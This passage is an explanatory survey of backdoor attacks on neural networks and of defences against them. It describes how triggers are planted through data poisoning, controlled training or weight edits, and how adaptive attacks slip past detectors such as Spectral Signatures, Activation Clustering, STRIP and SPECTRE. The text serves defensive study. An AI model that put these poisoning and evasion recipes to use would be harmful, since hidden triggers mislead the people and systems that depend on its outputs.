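# Defences against neural network backdoors, and what symbolic knowledge adds

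## How a backdoor is planted and how success is measured

A backdoor in a neural network is behaviour that someone has planted in the model to appear only when an input carries a particular trigger. On all other inputs the network works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. The first demonstrations date from 2017, and most of the evidence since then concerns image classifiers. Backdoors are a practical concern because few people train a network from scratch on data they have checked themselves. Instead, they collect pictures from the internet, rent a cloud service to do the training, or download a finished model. Most defenders look for traces of tampering in the data, the inputs or the weights (the numbers a network learns in training). Some researchers have instead tried surrounding the network with logical rules, so that a compromised network has less influence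 on the whole system's output.

The best-known case is the stop-sign attack in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used a dataset of 8,612 pictures of American traffic signs. A network had to sort these into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The researchers added a sticker about the size of a Post-it note to some of the stop signs and labelled those pictures as speed limits. They made three versions of the attack, using a yellow square, a bomb and a flower as the sticker. The resulting networks classified between 90% and 94% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. On pictures without a sticker, their average accuracy was 87% to 90%, against 90% for a network trained without the altered pictures. The researchers then put a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

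The basic result stands, but one photograph is weak evidence of how the attack would work on real roads, and the average figures make the attack look somewhat more successful than it was. In the bomb version, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which an owner who checked accuracy class by class could have noticed.

To state it formally, write f for the network, x for an input and y for its correct label. Let τ be the function that inserts the trigger (here, it pastes on the sticker), and let y_t be the target label, the output the attacker wants. An ideal backdoored model satisfies two conditions:

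f(x) = y on clean inputs, and f(τ(x)) = y_t on triggered ones.

Real networks meet both conditions for most inputs but not all, so researchers report percentages. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slightly more general form in which the target may depend on the true label. Gu and colleagues had already tried this on handwritten digits, using a trigger that made the network classify each digit as the next one up.

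All of these are targeted attacks, because the attacker needs one chosen output. An untargeted attack only requires that f(τ(x)) differ from y. Gu and colleagues approximated one by giving stickered signs random wrong labels. Accuracy on such signs fell to 1.3%, while a network without the backdoor scored 82% on stickered pictures, so the sticker itself explains only a small part of the drop.

An adversarial example also produces a wrong label, but the attacker leaves the network's training alone and searches for a small change to the input that fools it. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in a model that nobody has tampered with. In principle, running the same input through an honestly trained network distinguishes the two attacks, since a pure backdoor trigger should leave that network's answer unchanged. A backdoor also gives the attacker more freedom in choosing the trigger.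 Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, note that earlier researchers who fooled face recognition with eyeglasses had to design a special pair for each wearer. With a backdoor, an ordinary pair from a shop works for anyone who knows which pair to buy. The two kinds of attack can overlap, though. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, describe attackers who first compute an adversarial perturbation and then use it as the trigger in poisoned data.

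### Three ways in

The weakest attacker can only add training data. Chen and colleagues assume such an attacker, who knows neither the network's design nor the rest of the training set. They used a dataset of about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. They added 57 faces wearing a particular pair of purple sunglasses to the training data, all labelled with the name of the person the attacker wanted to impersonate. The trained system identified more than 90% of test faces in those sunglasses as that person.

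Nothing unusual has to happen during training for this to work. As Guo and colleagues write it out, the network's owner minimises the ordinary loss L, the penalty for wrong answers, over a dataset that now has two parts:

minimise Σ L(f(x_i), y_i) + Σ L(f(τ(x_j)), y_t).

The first sum is over the clean examples and the second is over the poisoned ones. A large network has enough capacity to make both sums small. It learns to recognise signs, and it also learns that a sticker means "speed limit".

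A malicious trainer has more freedom, because it can alter the data, the labels, the loss and every setting of the training run. Gu and colleagues describe a user who sends a network design and a dataset to an outside company and accepts the trained network if it reaches an agreed accuracy on images the user has held back. A network with a good backdoor passes this check because the held-back images don't contain the trigger.

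Finally, an attacker can edit the weights of a finished model. Gu and colleagues tried a mild form of this. They took a network trained on stickered American signs and retrained it on clean Swedish ones, as an unsuspecting user might. Part of the backdoor survived, and the new network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of stickered ones. They then returned to the American network, multiplied the weights leading into the neurons that responded to the sticker by 20, and repeated the retraining. Accuracy on stickered signs dropped to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%.

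An attacker can plant a backdoor by changing a model's weights directly, which no inspection of the training data would reveal. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists attacks through shared model repositories and through induced memory faults, including one that needs only one flipped bit. Guo and colleagues left direct weight changes out of their 2022 survey as inflexible and of limited interest, but that judgement now looks mistaken.

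### Dirty labels and clean labels

Data-poisoning attacks also differ in how they treat labels. The stop-sign attack is a dirty-label attack because it labels a picture of a stop sign "speed limit", a mismatch that a person looking through the dataset would see. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only pictures that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct. In the traffic-sign example, the attacker would put stickers on speed-limit signs and keep the "speed limit" label.

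Simply adding a patch to correctly labelled training pictures barely works. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, poisoned 25 of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images of ten kinds of object. A BadNets-style patch sent 88.12% of triggered test images to the target class when the poisoned pictures' labels were changed, but only 2.60% when the labels were correct. The network can learn to label a picture of a bird "bird" from the bird itself, so training does little to make it rely on the patch. They found that simple clean-label triggers became effective only when the attacker poisoned a very large share of the target class, about 70% on CIFAR-10.

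### What a trigger can look like

The form of the trigger matters to a defender because every defence relies on an assumption about that form. In language models, a trigger may be a phrase or a condition. For images, at least eight kinds of trigger are worth distinguishing.

The patch in BadNets is the easiest trigger to look for because it occupies one small region and its pixels hardly vary. It also produces distinctive activity inside the network. In one of the traffic-sign models, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the sticker was present.

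Chen and colleagues spread the trigger across the whole picture. Their Blended attack mixes a pattern k, such as a Hello Kitty drawing, into the image x:

τ(x) = α·k + (1 − α)·x.

The attacker chooses a small α for the training pictures, so that the drawing is hard to see, and a larger α during the attack, when nobody is likely to be checking. With 115 poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. The poisoned images no longer have a suspicious region, but they all contain the same faint drawing.

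WaNet uses a slight warp as its trigger, without adding any content to the image. Nguyen and Tran lay a coarse grid over the image, draw a small random displacement for each grid point, and interpolate these into a smooth warping field, which they apply to every triggered image. The first networks they trained this way learned pixel-level traces of the warping procedure, which an existing defence could detect. They therefore added a second group of training images, warped by other random fields and correctly labelled, so that the chosen warp was the only reliable cue. On CIFAR-10, the final network classified 94.15% of clean images correctly and assigned 99.55% of warped ones to the target class. Human testers failed to spot 38.6% of the warped images, against 8.7% for patches. The attacker must control training, because the method specifies how the training run mixes its data.

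FTrojan hides its trigger in an image's frequencies, which describe how quickly brightness or colour varies from one pixel to the next. In *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021) first separate colour from brightness, because human eyes are less sensitive to small changes in colour. They cut the colour channels into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, transform each block into its frequency components, raise one middle and one high component by a fixed amount, and transform back, which changes each pixel very slightly. With 5% of the training data poisoned, more than 99% of triggered images reached the target label on all five datasets, and clean accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point.

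A defender can inspect the frequencies too. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) reports that many existing triggers, including ones designed in pixel space, leave strong high-frequency artefacts, and that a detector based on these artefacts had an average detection rate of 98.50%. It also shows how to make smoother triggers without the artefacts. According to *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023), FTrojan's trigger remains visible in the frequency domain.

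Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, took their trigger from everyday photography. Their attack, ReFool, adds a faint second scene to a picture, as if the camera had stood behind a window:

τ(x) = x + x_R ⊗ k,

where x_R is the reflected scene and k a filter that dims, blurs or doubles it. The reflected scenes vary from picture to picture, so a defender will not find one recurring pattern. The labels stay correct. Liu and colleagues report success rates of at least 75.16% with less than 3.27% of the training data poisoned. Others found the attack weaker and easier to see. When Wang and colleagues ran the published code on a set of German traffic signs, it succeeded 56.52% of the time, and Nguyen and Tran's testers missed only 2.3% of the reflection images.

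Narcissus solves the clean-label problem by computing the trigger instead of picking one. The attacker trains a stand-in model on public images from other sources, tunes it on some examples of the target class, and searches for the small perturbation δ that makes the stand-in most confident that those examples belong to their own class. The resulting δ concentrates the features the model associates with that class. With birds as the target class in CIFAR-10, adding δ to 25 correctly labelled images gave a 97.36% success rate, compared with 2.60% for the simple patch. On a dataset of celebrity faces, poisoning three of 12,454 images gave 99.89%. Zeng and colleagues triple the strength of δ at test time, which raises the success rate. A simple frequency check detected their first triggers because they contained many high-frequency artefacts, but it failed once the researchers restricted the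 search to smooth perturbations.

All the triggers so far, apart from the reflections, apply one fixed pattern or transformation to every image. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), Nguyen and Tran instead use a second network to generate a separate pattern for each image. During training, they also paste patterns onto the wrong images and keep the correct labels, so that a pattern made for one image does nothing on another. A defender who recovers one pattern therefore learns about only one image. *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (2022) adopts the idea on the ground that current defences easily detect universal triggers.

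A semantic trigger is a natural feature of the scene. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) used green cars, cars with racing stripes, and cars in front of a striped wall, in a setting where many participants train one shared model on their own data. CIFAR contains only 30, 21 and 12 such pictures respectively. *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection* (2022) notes that the attacker does not have to modify any image. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) uses an image-editing model to add black sunglasses, with realistic shape and shading, to faces that lack them. The pixels of such a picture contain nothing out of place, so a defender can find only an unusual correlation between the feature, such as green cars or sunglasses, and the wrong answer.

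### Measuring the attack, and the defence

Three numbers recur in nearly every experiment. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples the attacker has altered. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the network labels correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's intended result.

Suppose an attacker alters 500 of the 50,000 training images for a ten-class classifier. The poisoning rate is 500/50,000, or 1%. The test set holds 10,000 images, 1,000 from each class. The network labels 9,400 correctly, so clean accuracy is 94%. The attack success rate (ASR) excludes the 1,000 test images that already belong to the target class. If the network assigns the target label to 8,820 of the other 9,000 when the trigger is added, ASR is 8,820/9,000, or 98%.

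Including the target class can inflate the ASR. A perfect classifier with no backdoor would correctly give the 1,000 images in that class the target label, and would appear to have an ASR of 10%. Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude these images, but the formula that Abbasi and colleagues give covers the whole test set, so low ASR figures from different papers may not be comparable. Chen and colleagues use a stricter criterion for success, counting an attack only if the network's confidence exceeds 0.85.

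Now let someone apply a defence to this network. The table gives two possible outcomes.

| | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored network | 94% | 98% |
| After a useful defence | 93% | 5% |
| After a defence that reduces the network to random guessing | 10% | 10% |

Attack success rate (ASR) alone is not enough to judge a defence, because a useless network can also have a low ASR. With ten classes, a network that guesses at random hits the target label only about one time in ten. A network that answers "frog" to everything has an ASR of zero, provided the target is not "frog". Guo and colleagues therefore require what they call harmless removal, meaning that ASR falls close to zero while clean accuracy stays about where it was.

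Februus is a defence that finds the region of a picture that contributes most to the network's answer, cuts it out and paints in a plausible replacement. This makes sense when the trigger is a sticker, but Wang and colleagues found that it worked badly against FTrojan, whose trigger is spread across the whole picture. On German traffic signs, Februus lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 88.62% to 72.82%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 97.56% to 22.15%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell to 10.60%, roughly the level of guessing, and the backdoor still worked three times out of four.

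Even together, the two numbers don't show whether triggered images are classified correctly. A low ASR means that triggered images rarely receive the target label, but they may still receive another wrong one. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts as success, so the relevant measure is accuracy on triggered inputs.

### What the defender holds

The defences someone can use depend on what they have access to. A company that collects data and trains its own model can examine the training set, remove suspicious examples and retrain. A customer who receives a finished model cannot do this, which is why Nguyen and Tran exclude training-data defences.

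The customer may have a small set of trusted, clean examples, which can be used to measure accuracy and to retrain or adjust the network slightly. These examples cannot reveal a backdoor by themselves, because they test only the first of the definition's two conditions. A customer who also has access to the weights (white-box access) can record which neurons respond to which inputs, or use optimisation to search for a pattern that makes the network give every input the same label.

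Someone who uses a model through an online service often has only query access, meaning they can submit inputs and see the labels or probabilities the model returns. They can still test a suspicious image by altering it, for instance by overlaying other pictures, and checking whether the output stays unusually stable.

A company that trains its own model seems to have all of this except, possibly, the small clean set. An attacker who has reached the sources it collects data from may also have reached the examples it trusts.

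## Detecting poisoned examples in training data and at run time

A defender who suspects poisoning can examine examples one at a time, either in the training set or as inputs to a running model. Because the defender doesn't know the trigger, every such test relies on a side effect that triggers are assumed to share, such as unusual activations inside the network or a predicted label that stays the same when the rest of the image changes. The founding methods, published between 2018 and 2023, did very well against the attacks their inventors tried, but attackers have since found triggers that lack these side effects.

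### Spectral Signatures

The later layers of a network condense an input into a list of numbers, its latent representation, from which the final layer computes the label. A trigger alone predicts the target label, so training tends to make the network represent it strongly. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) uses this idea in a five-step filter for training data.

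1. Train a network on the whole dataset, poison included.
2. For each label, compute the representation r_i of every example that carries the label, and subtract the class mean r̄.
3. Find the direction v in which these centred representations vary most. (If they form the rows of a matrix, v is its top right singular vector.)
4. Give each example the score ((r_i − r̄) · v)², its squared distance from the mean along v.
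5. Delete the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have added, and retrain from scratch.

Suppose eight examples are labelled "bird" and each is represented by two numbers. Six are real birds, at (0, 3), (0, −3), (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The other two are planes with a trigger, both at (4, 0). The mean is (1, 0). After centring, the squared horizontal coordinates add up to 28 and the squared vertical ones to 22, while the cross terms cancel, so v is horizontal. Each plane scores 3² = 9. The birds at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) score 4, and the rest score 1 or 0. A defender who allows for two poisoned examples deletes the top three, which removes both planes and one real bird. Scoring by plain distance from the mean would have worked less well, because the birds at (0, 3) and (0, −3) are slightly farther from it than the planes are.

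If the planes are at (2, 0) instead, the horizontal sum drops to 10, the vertical sum is still 22, and v becomes vertical. Both planes then score 0, the lowest score in the class, so the defender deletes three real birds.

Tran and colleagues prove a condition that rules this out. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, Δ the difference between the clean and poisoned means, and σ² a limit on how much either group varies in any direction. Mixing the groups adds a term ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ to the covariance, which stretches the cloud of points along Δ. If

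‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some cut-off along v puts all but a fraction ε of each group on its own side. At ε = 5% the means must be about 11σ apart, and at 1% about 24σ. The constant 6 is loose, but the direction of the effect matters for later attacks: the rarer the poison, the farther it must stand from the clean data before this guarantee applies.

They tested the filter on CIFAR-10, adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. The triggers were single pixels and small X or L shapes. In most runs the filter left between zero and ten poisoned images. The worst result came from plane images with one grey pixel, where 57 of the 250 poisoned images remained. Even so, retraining cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% on the same test images for a network trained without poison. Clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%. The filter found nothing when they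 applied it directly to pixels, which supports the idea that the network amplifies the trigger.

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) re-examines the spectral signature method for models that process program code. Every attack tested on these models had a 100% success rate, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

### Activation Clustering

A backdoored network labels a real bird "bird" because it finds bird features, but it gives a triggered plane the same label because it finds plane features plus a trigger. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) therefore expect the examples in a poisoned class to fall into two groups.

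The defender trains a network on the untrusted data, records the last hidden layer's activations for every example, and groups them by label. The defender then compresses each example's activations to ten numbers and, for each label, runs k-means with two clusters, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until nothing changes. K-means also splits a clean class in two, so the defender still has to decide whether one of the clusters is poison.

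The relative size of the two clusters is one clue to poisoning. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, though some split 70/30, while a class with 15% poison split 85/15. The silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the points, was less dependable, since poisoned and clean warning signs both scored 0.09. The best check was to retrain without the suspect cluster and use the new network to label it. Let l be the number of removed examples that get the label they already had, and p the number that get the most common other label. A ratio l/p below 1 indicates poison. For handwritten zeros, the ratio was 0.01 with poison and 15.18 without.

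When 10% of each digit class was poisoned, the clusters separated the poison with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.61% for clusters of raw pixels. Accuracy was 100% on American traffic signs and on film reviews where the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse". Filters made for text, such as ONION, examine the words themselves. Clustering also worked when Chen and colleagues merged sevens, eights and nines into one class, which could have led k-means to separate the digits instead of the poison. They then corrected the poisoned examples' labels and continued training, which took 14 passes through the repaired examples instead of 80 through the full dataset.

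These tests used a lot of poison, between 10% and 33% of a class. On the traffic signs, the team could not plant a backdoor with 10% or less. They saw no obvious way for an attacker with access only to the data to get around the method, but they called for more work on the question. Subtle triggers already looked like a problem for feature clustering in general. Guo and colleagues give a single altered pixel on CIFAR-10 as a case where clean and poisoned representations do not separate well. In their single-pixel results, however, Tran and colleagues left only 7 and 0 of 500 such images in the data, so how a defender searches the representations must matter too.

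### Anti-Backdoor Learning

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) compared how fast a network learns clean and poisoned examples. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine different attacks and tracked the average loss on each group. Under six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned examples was almost zero after two epochs (full passes through the data), when the network was still making many mistakes on clean ones. It is easier for a network to learn that a sticker always means "bird" than to learn what birds look like. The loss on poisoned examples fell faster under stronger attacks.

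Deleting low-loss examples early in training misses some poisoned examples, because their loss is still high at that point. With the strongest attacks, 50 or 100 remaining poisoned examples are enough to implant the backdoor. Waiting doesn't help, because many clean examples also have a low loss later in training. The method therefore first widens the gap in loss between poisoned and clean examples, and then uses the few poisoned examples it catches.

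For the first 20 of 100 epochs, the defender minimises the average of

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ,

where ℓ is the loss on one example and γ = 0.5. An example with a loss of 0.8 trains normally. If its loss falls to 0.3, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up towards 0.5. Clean examples hover around that level, while poisoned ones fall so fast that they break through it. The defender then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss as a suspect set B, and calls the rest C. For the remaining epochs the objective is

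minimise (average loss on C) − (average loss on B).

The minus sign trains the network to get the labels in B wrong. Since nearly all poisoned examples share one target label, this weakens the link between trigger and target even for poisoned examples still in C.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell from 97.73% to 7.69%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 83.55% to 84.76%. For two clean-label attacks, ASR fell to 0.09% and 0%. It was still 16.23% for the Blended attack and 18.46% for an attack with input-dependent triggers. Li and colleagues suspect that blended patterns are harder to isolate because they resemble natural variation in the background. When they raised the share of poisoned data to 70%, those two attacks still succeeded more than 60% of the time, though they reasonably note that nobody should train on such a dataset.

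Abbasi and colleagues describe two later methods that refine the isolation step. One keeps moving examples between a clean pool and a suspect pool during training, and the other repeats the isolation to reduce false alarms. They warn that attacks can still get past such defences if they poison a very small share of the data or use triggers with a learning curve like that of clean data.

### Attacks on latent separability

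All three methods assume that poisoned examples can be separated from clean ones, either in latent space or by how fast the model learns them. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) challenges the assumption about latent space with an attacker who can only alter some of the training data. Earlier attackers had also hidden poisoned examples in latent space, but they needed control of the training run.

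The main trick is to add the trigger to some extra images and leave their labels correct. A network that relied on the trigger alone would misclassify these images, so it has to use the trigger together with the rest of the image. The representations of poisoned images then combine both and move closer to the clean ones, as the planes moved from (4, 0) to (2, 0).

The correctly labelled images also make the backdoor less reliable. To compensate, the attacker makes the trigger weaker in the training data than in the attack, as in the original Blended attack. In Adaptive-Blend, the attacker cuts a drawing into 16 squares, adds a random half of them to each altered training image at 15% opacity, and uses the whole drawing at 20% opacity in the attack. In Adaptive-Patch, each altered training image gets one of four translucent patches, and each attack image gets two opaque ones. Varying the trigger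 also keeps the poisoned examples from forming a tight cluster.

Qi and colleagues used 150 mislabelled images on CIFAR-10 for each attack, plus 150 correctly labelled ones for Adaptive-Blend and 300 for Adaptive-Patch. They tested the two filters from 2018 and two from 2021, SCAn and SPECTRE. Abbasi and colleagues explain that SPECTRE estimates the mean and spread of the clean data in a way that a few outliers can't distort, then rescales the space so that clean data vary equally in every direction. In the example with the birds, this would put the planes at about 2.4 on the horizontal axis and the most extreme birds at about 1.6 on the vertical one, so the planes would stand out again.

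The table gives the share of mislabelled poison that each filter removed, averaged over three runs.

| Attack | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 98.0% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| Blended | 53.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.4% |
| Input-dependent | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% |
| Source-specific | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Clean-label | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100.0% |
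| Adaptive-Blend | 13.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A source-specific trigger works only on images of one chosen class, for instance on stop signs but not on yield signs. SPECTRE defended against this attack and every other ordinary attack, but missed nearly all of the adaptive poison. After SPECTRE and retraining, Adaptive-Blend still succeeded 69.0% of the time and Adaptive-Patch 94.8%. Evading detection weakens the attack somewhat. Without any defence, Adaptive-Blend succeeds 76.5% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the ordinary Blended attack.

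Activation Clustering did badly even against attackers who made no effort to evade it, probably because there was so little poison. The 150 poisoned images made up about 3% of the target class, far less than in the original experiments, and when Qi and colleagues doubled the number, the method caught 85.3% of the Blended poison. The older filter by Tran and colleagues removed 62.9% of the source-specific poison, yet the trigger still worked on the retrained network 96.4% of the time, so catching most of the poison may achieve nothing. The filter also deletes examples from every class, poisoned or not, and in these tests it removed 15% of a clean dataset.

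The filters began to detect the adaptive attacks once the attacks used 1,000 mislabelled images, because a pattern that common leaves a strong signal despite the correctly labelled images. Detection also depends on the network and dataset. Spectral Signatures removed more than half the adaptive poison on a larger network called VGG-16, and 74.4% of Adaptive-Patch on German traffic signs. But SPECTRE caught none of the ordinary Blended, input-dependent or source-specific poison on those signs, so its near-perfect results in the table don't carry over to other data.

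Clean labels and warps aren't enough by themselves to defeat these filters. Qi and colleagues plotted the representations of images poisoned with WaNet's warp and ReFool's reflections, at a poisoning rate of 2%, and found that they clearly separate from those of clean images. Images poisoned by the clean-label attack in the table separate too. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) presents a clean-label attack whose poisoned images don't. The researchers told Spectral Signatures which class to search, and 100 of the 800 images in that class were poisoned. For most pairs of source and target class, none of the 135 images it flagged were poisoned. An attacker can therefore evade such a filter by placing the poison close to the target class in latent space.

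Detecting poison by learning speed worked no better at low poisoning rates. Anti-Backdoor Learning sets aside 1% of the data as suspect, or about 500 of 50,000 images, assuming that far more than that is poisoned. With 150 mislabelled images, at most 30% of the suspect set could be poison. Qi and colleagues measured 4.2% for the BadNets patch, 0.4% for Blended and zero for both adaptive attacks. The second stage, which unlearns the suspect set, would then unlearn almost entirely clean examples.

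Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED) tracks how the arrangement of representations changes from layer to layer, so an attacker has to hide the poison in many layers instead of one. Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *TED-LaST* that adaptive attacks can distort that arrangement too. Their version uses the labels when it tracks an example and gives some layers more weight than others. They report that it catches attacks that TED misses, including a new one they designed to shift the malicious task during poisoning. Independent attackers will have to test that claim.

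*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses an outside model, CLIP, to help find poisoned examples. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions on other data, so its judgement of an image doesn't depend on a network trained on the poisoned dataset. The method uses the entropy (uncertainty) of predictions to split the dataset into clean and poisoned parts. The defender then still needs a good repair method. In the paper's tests of older repair methods, a clean-label attack called CTRL kept an ASR of 98.5% after fine-pruning, even though the defender had 5% of the training data as trusted, clean examples. Using CLIP also requires some trust in whoever trained it. Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable, because theorists have proved that detection is impossible without assumptions about the data.

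### STRIP

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tests the inputs to a finished model. The method relies on the property that makes a simple trigger convenient for an attacker, which is that it works on any picture. Such a trigger should still work when another picture is laid over it.

The defender makes N copies of the incoming image and blends each with a different clean image drawn at random. In one example, a handwritten 8 is blended separately with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the network's predictions vary from copy to copy. When the same 8 carries this model's trigger, a small square in the corner, the network classifies every copy as a 7.

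To measure this variation, the defender computes the Shannon entropy of the network's predicted probabilities p_i,

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

and averages it over the copies. Take a classifier with two labels. If a blended copy gets probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, then

H = 0.98 × 0.029 + 0.02 × 5.64 ≈ 0.03 + 0.11 = 0.14 bits.

If a copy gets probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, its entropy is H = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit. An input whose copies average 0.14 bits is suspicious because its label hardly depends on the defender's changes.

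The defender can use clean images to set the cut-off so that 1% of them fall below it, which means refusing 10,000 of every million clean inputs. At that setting, Gao and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of triggered images got through overall. In some tests on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, they report that no clean images were refused and no triggered images got through. The defender needs the output probabilities and a small clean set, but no access to the weights. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extends the test beyond images.

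Gao and colleagues claim only that STRIP detects triggers that work on any input, and some variants of these, which is a serious limit. An input-dependent trigger is fitted to one image, and an overlay changes that image. A source-specific trigger works only when the network detects the right source class, and the overlay dilutes the evidence for that class. In both cases the blended copies should get varied labels, as a clean image's copies do, so the input passes the test. Overlays probably disrupt a warping trigger in the same way, since the added picture brings in unwarped edges. Clean-label poisoning makes no direct difference, because STRIP does not use training labels and depends instead on how strongly the trained network reacts to the trigger.

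STRIP can miss a faint trigger, even one that works on every input. When Qi and colleagues allowed it to refuse 10% of clean inputs, it stopped every image with a BadNets patch but only 14.3% of Blended ones, hardly better than refusing inputs at random. Gao and colleagues had presented STRIP as insensitive to trigger size, even for drawings that cover the whole picture. Opacity may explain the difference. Qi's drawing had an opacity of 20%, and STRIP makes it fainter still by blending another image into the input.

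An attacker who controls training can manipulate the entropy directly. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) adds two terms to the training loss that penalise any shift in the entropy of blended images. Clean and triggered inputs then have nearly identical entropies, so no cut-off can separate them. The attack success rate and clean accuracy drop only slightly, from 99.97% to 95.16% and from 99.12% to 97.36% respectively. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) hides its backdoor in the design of the network and also evades STRIP, although the test involved only 20 images, with and without the trigger.

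### SCALE-UP

Many online services return a label without probabilities, so STRIP cannot compute an entropy. *SCALE-UP* (2023) needs only labels. The defender multiplies all the pixel values of an image by several factors, capping them at the maximum brightness, and submits the resulting copies. The score is the share of copies that keep the original label, and an input that scores above a chosen cut-off counts as triggered. Strong amplification washes out the details a network uses to recognise a bird or a plane, so a clean image's label tends to change, while a triggered image tends to keep the target label.

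The method has two versions. One uses no clean data, and the other uses a few clean images from each class, which lets the defender account for some classes naturally keeping their labels better than others.

Amplifying the pixel values exposes a black-and-white patch because the patch stays intact while everything around it fades. Black pixels have the value zero and stay black under any multiplication, and white pixels are already at the maximum. A faint blended drawing doesn't stay intact, because its pixels saturate along with the picture. Source-specific triggers should stop working once amplification has made the source object unrecognisable, and an input-dependent pattern may no longer match its altered image. The effect on a warp is harder to predict. Multiplying the pixels doesn't move them, so the distortion survives mild amplification, but it disappears wherever the image turns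 uniformly white.

Abbasi and colleagues report in general terms that attackers can evade these detectors with input-aware triggers, or with triggers built to withstand transformations. They also describe a successor called TeCo, which applies many kinds of corruption to an image instead of one and compares how the label changes under each. It does this on the theory that a triggered image resists some corruptions far better than others, while a clean image reacts more evenly. TeCo also works from labels alone and needs no clean data. As with STRIP, each test requires many extra queries, and unusual clean inputs can cause false alarms.

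## Testing a trained model: trigger reconstruction and weight statistics

STRIP and SCALE-UP test every input while a model is in use. A customer who has the model's weights and a few clean images may prefer to test the model once, before relying on it, by searching for a pattern that works as a trigger. If an unusually small pattern makes the model give every image the same label, the model may well have a backdoor. Other tests instead compare the model's outputs or weights with those of models known to be clean or backdoored.

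### Searching for the smallest trigger

Most methods for reconstructing triggers (trigger inversion) build on *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which measures how much of an image must change for the network to give it a particular label. In a clean traffic-sign network, getting every sign labelled "speed limit" takes a large change, because stop signs and warnings look different from speed limit signs. In a network with the BadNets backdoor, a small sticker is enough. Let δ_i be the size of the smallest change that makes the network assign label i to images of every class, and let |T| be the size of the attacker's trigger. For the attacker's target label t, δ_t can't exceed |T|, while for every other label δ_i should be much larger.

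The defender estimates these quantities by optimisation. A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1:

τ(x) = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

Where the mask is 1, the pattern covers the image completely, and where it is 0 the image stays as it was. For each label y_i in turn, the defender uses clean images x to

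minimise Σ L(f(τ(x)), y_i) + λ‖m‖₁ over m and Δ.

The first term is small when the network gives the altered images the label y_i. The second is a weight λ times the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of its entries. An opaque patch of 4 by 4 pixels has a norm of 16. Without this penalty, the search could cover every image with a picture of a speed-limit sign. Bolun Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images, once altered, still received the label. Because mask values can vary continuously, the defender can use gradient descent, which requires access to the network's weights.

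One search per label gives a list of norms, and the defender looks for one that is abnormally small. Suppose a network has five labels with norms of 100, 110, 95, 105 and 20. The median is 100. The distances from the median are 0, 10, 5, 5 and 80, and the median of those distances, the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 5. The anomaly index of a label is

|norm − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the norms follow a normal distribution. For the last label, the index is 80/(1.4826 × 5), or about 10.8, far above the usual threshold of 2. The label with a norm of 110 scores only 1.3, and even a high score wouldn't make it suspicious, because only small masks are. A test using the mean and ordinary standard deviation would have missed the backdoor, because the norm of 20 inflates the standard deviation to about 33, leaving the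 last label just under two standard deviations below the mean.

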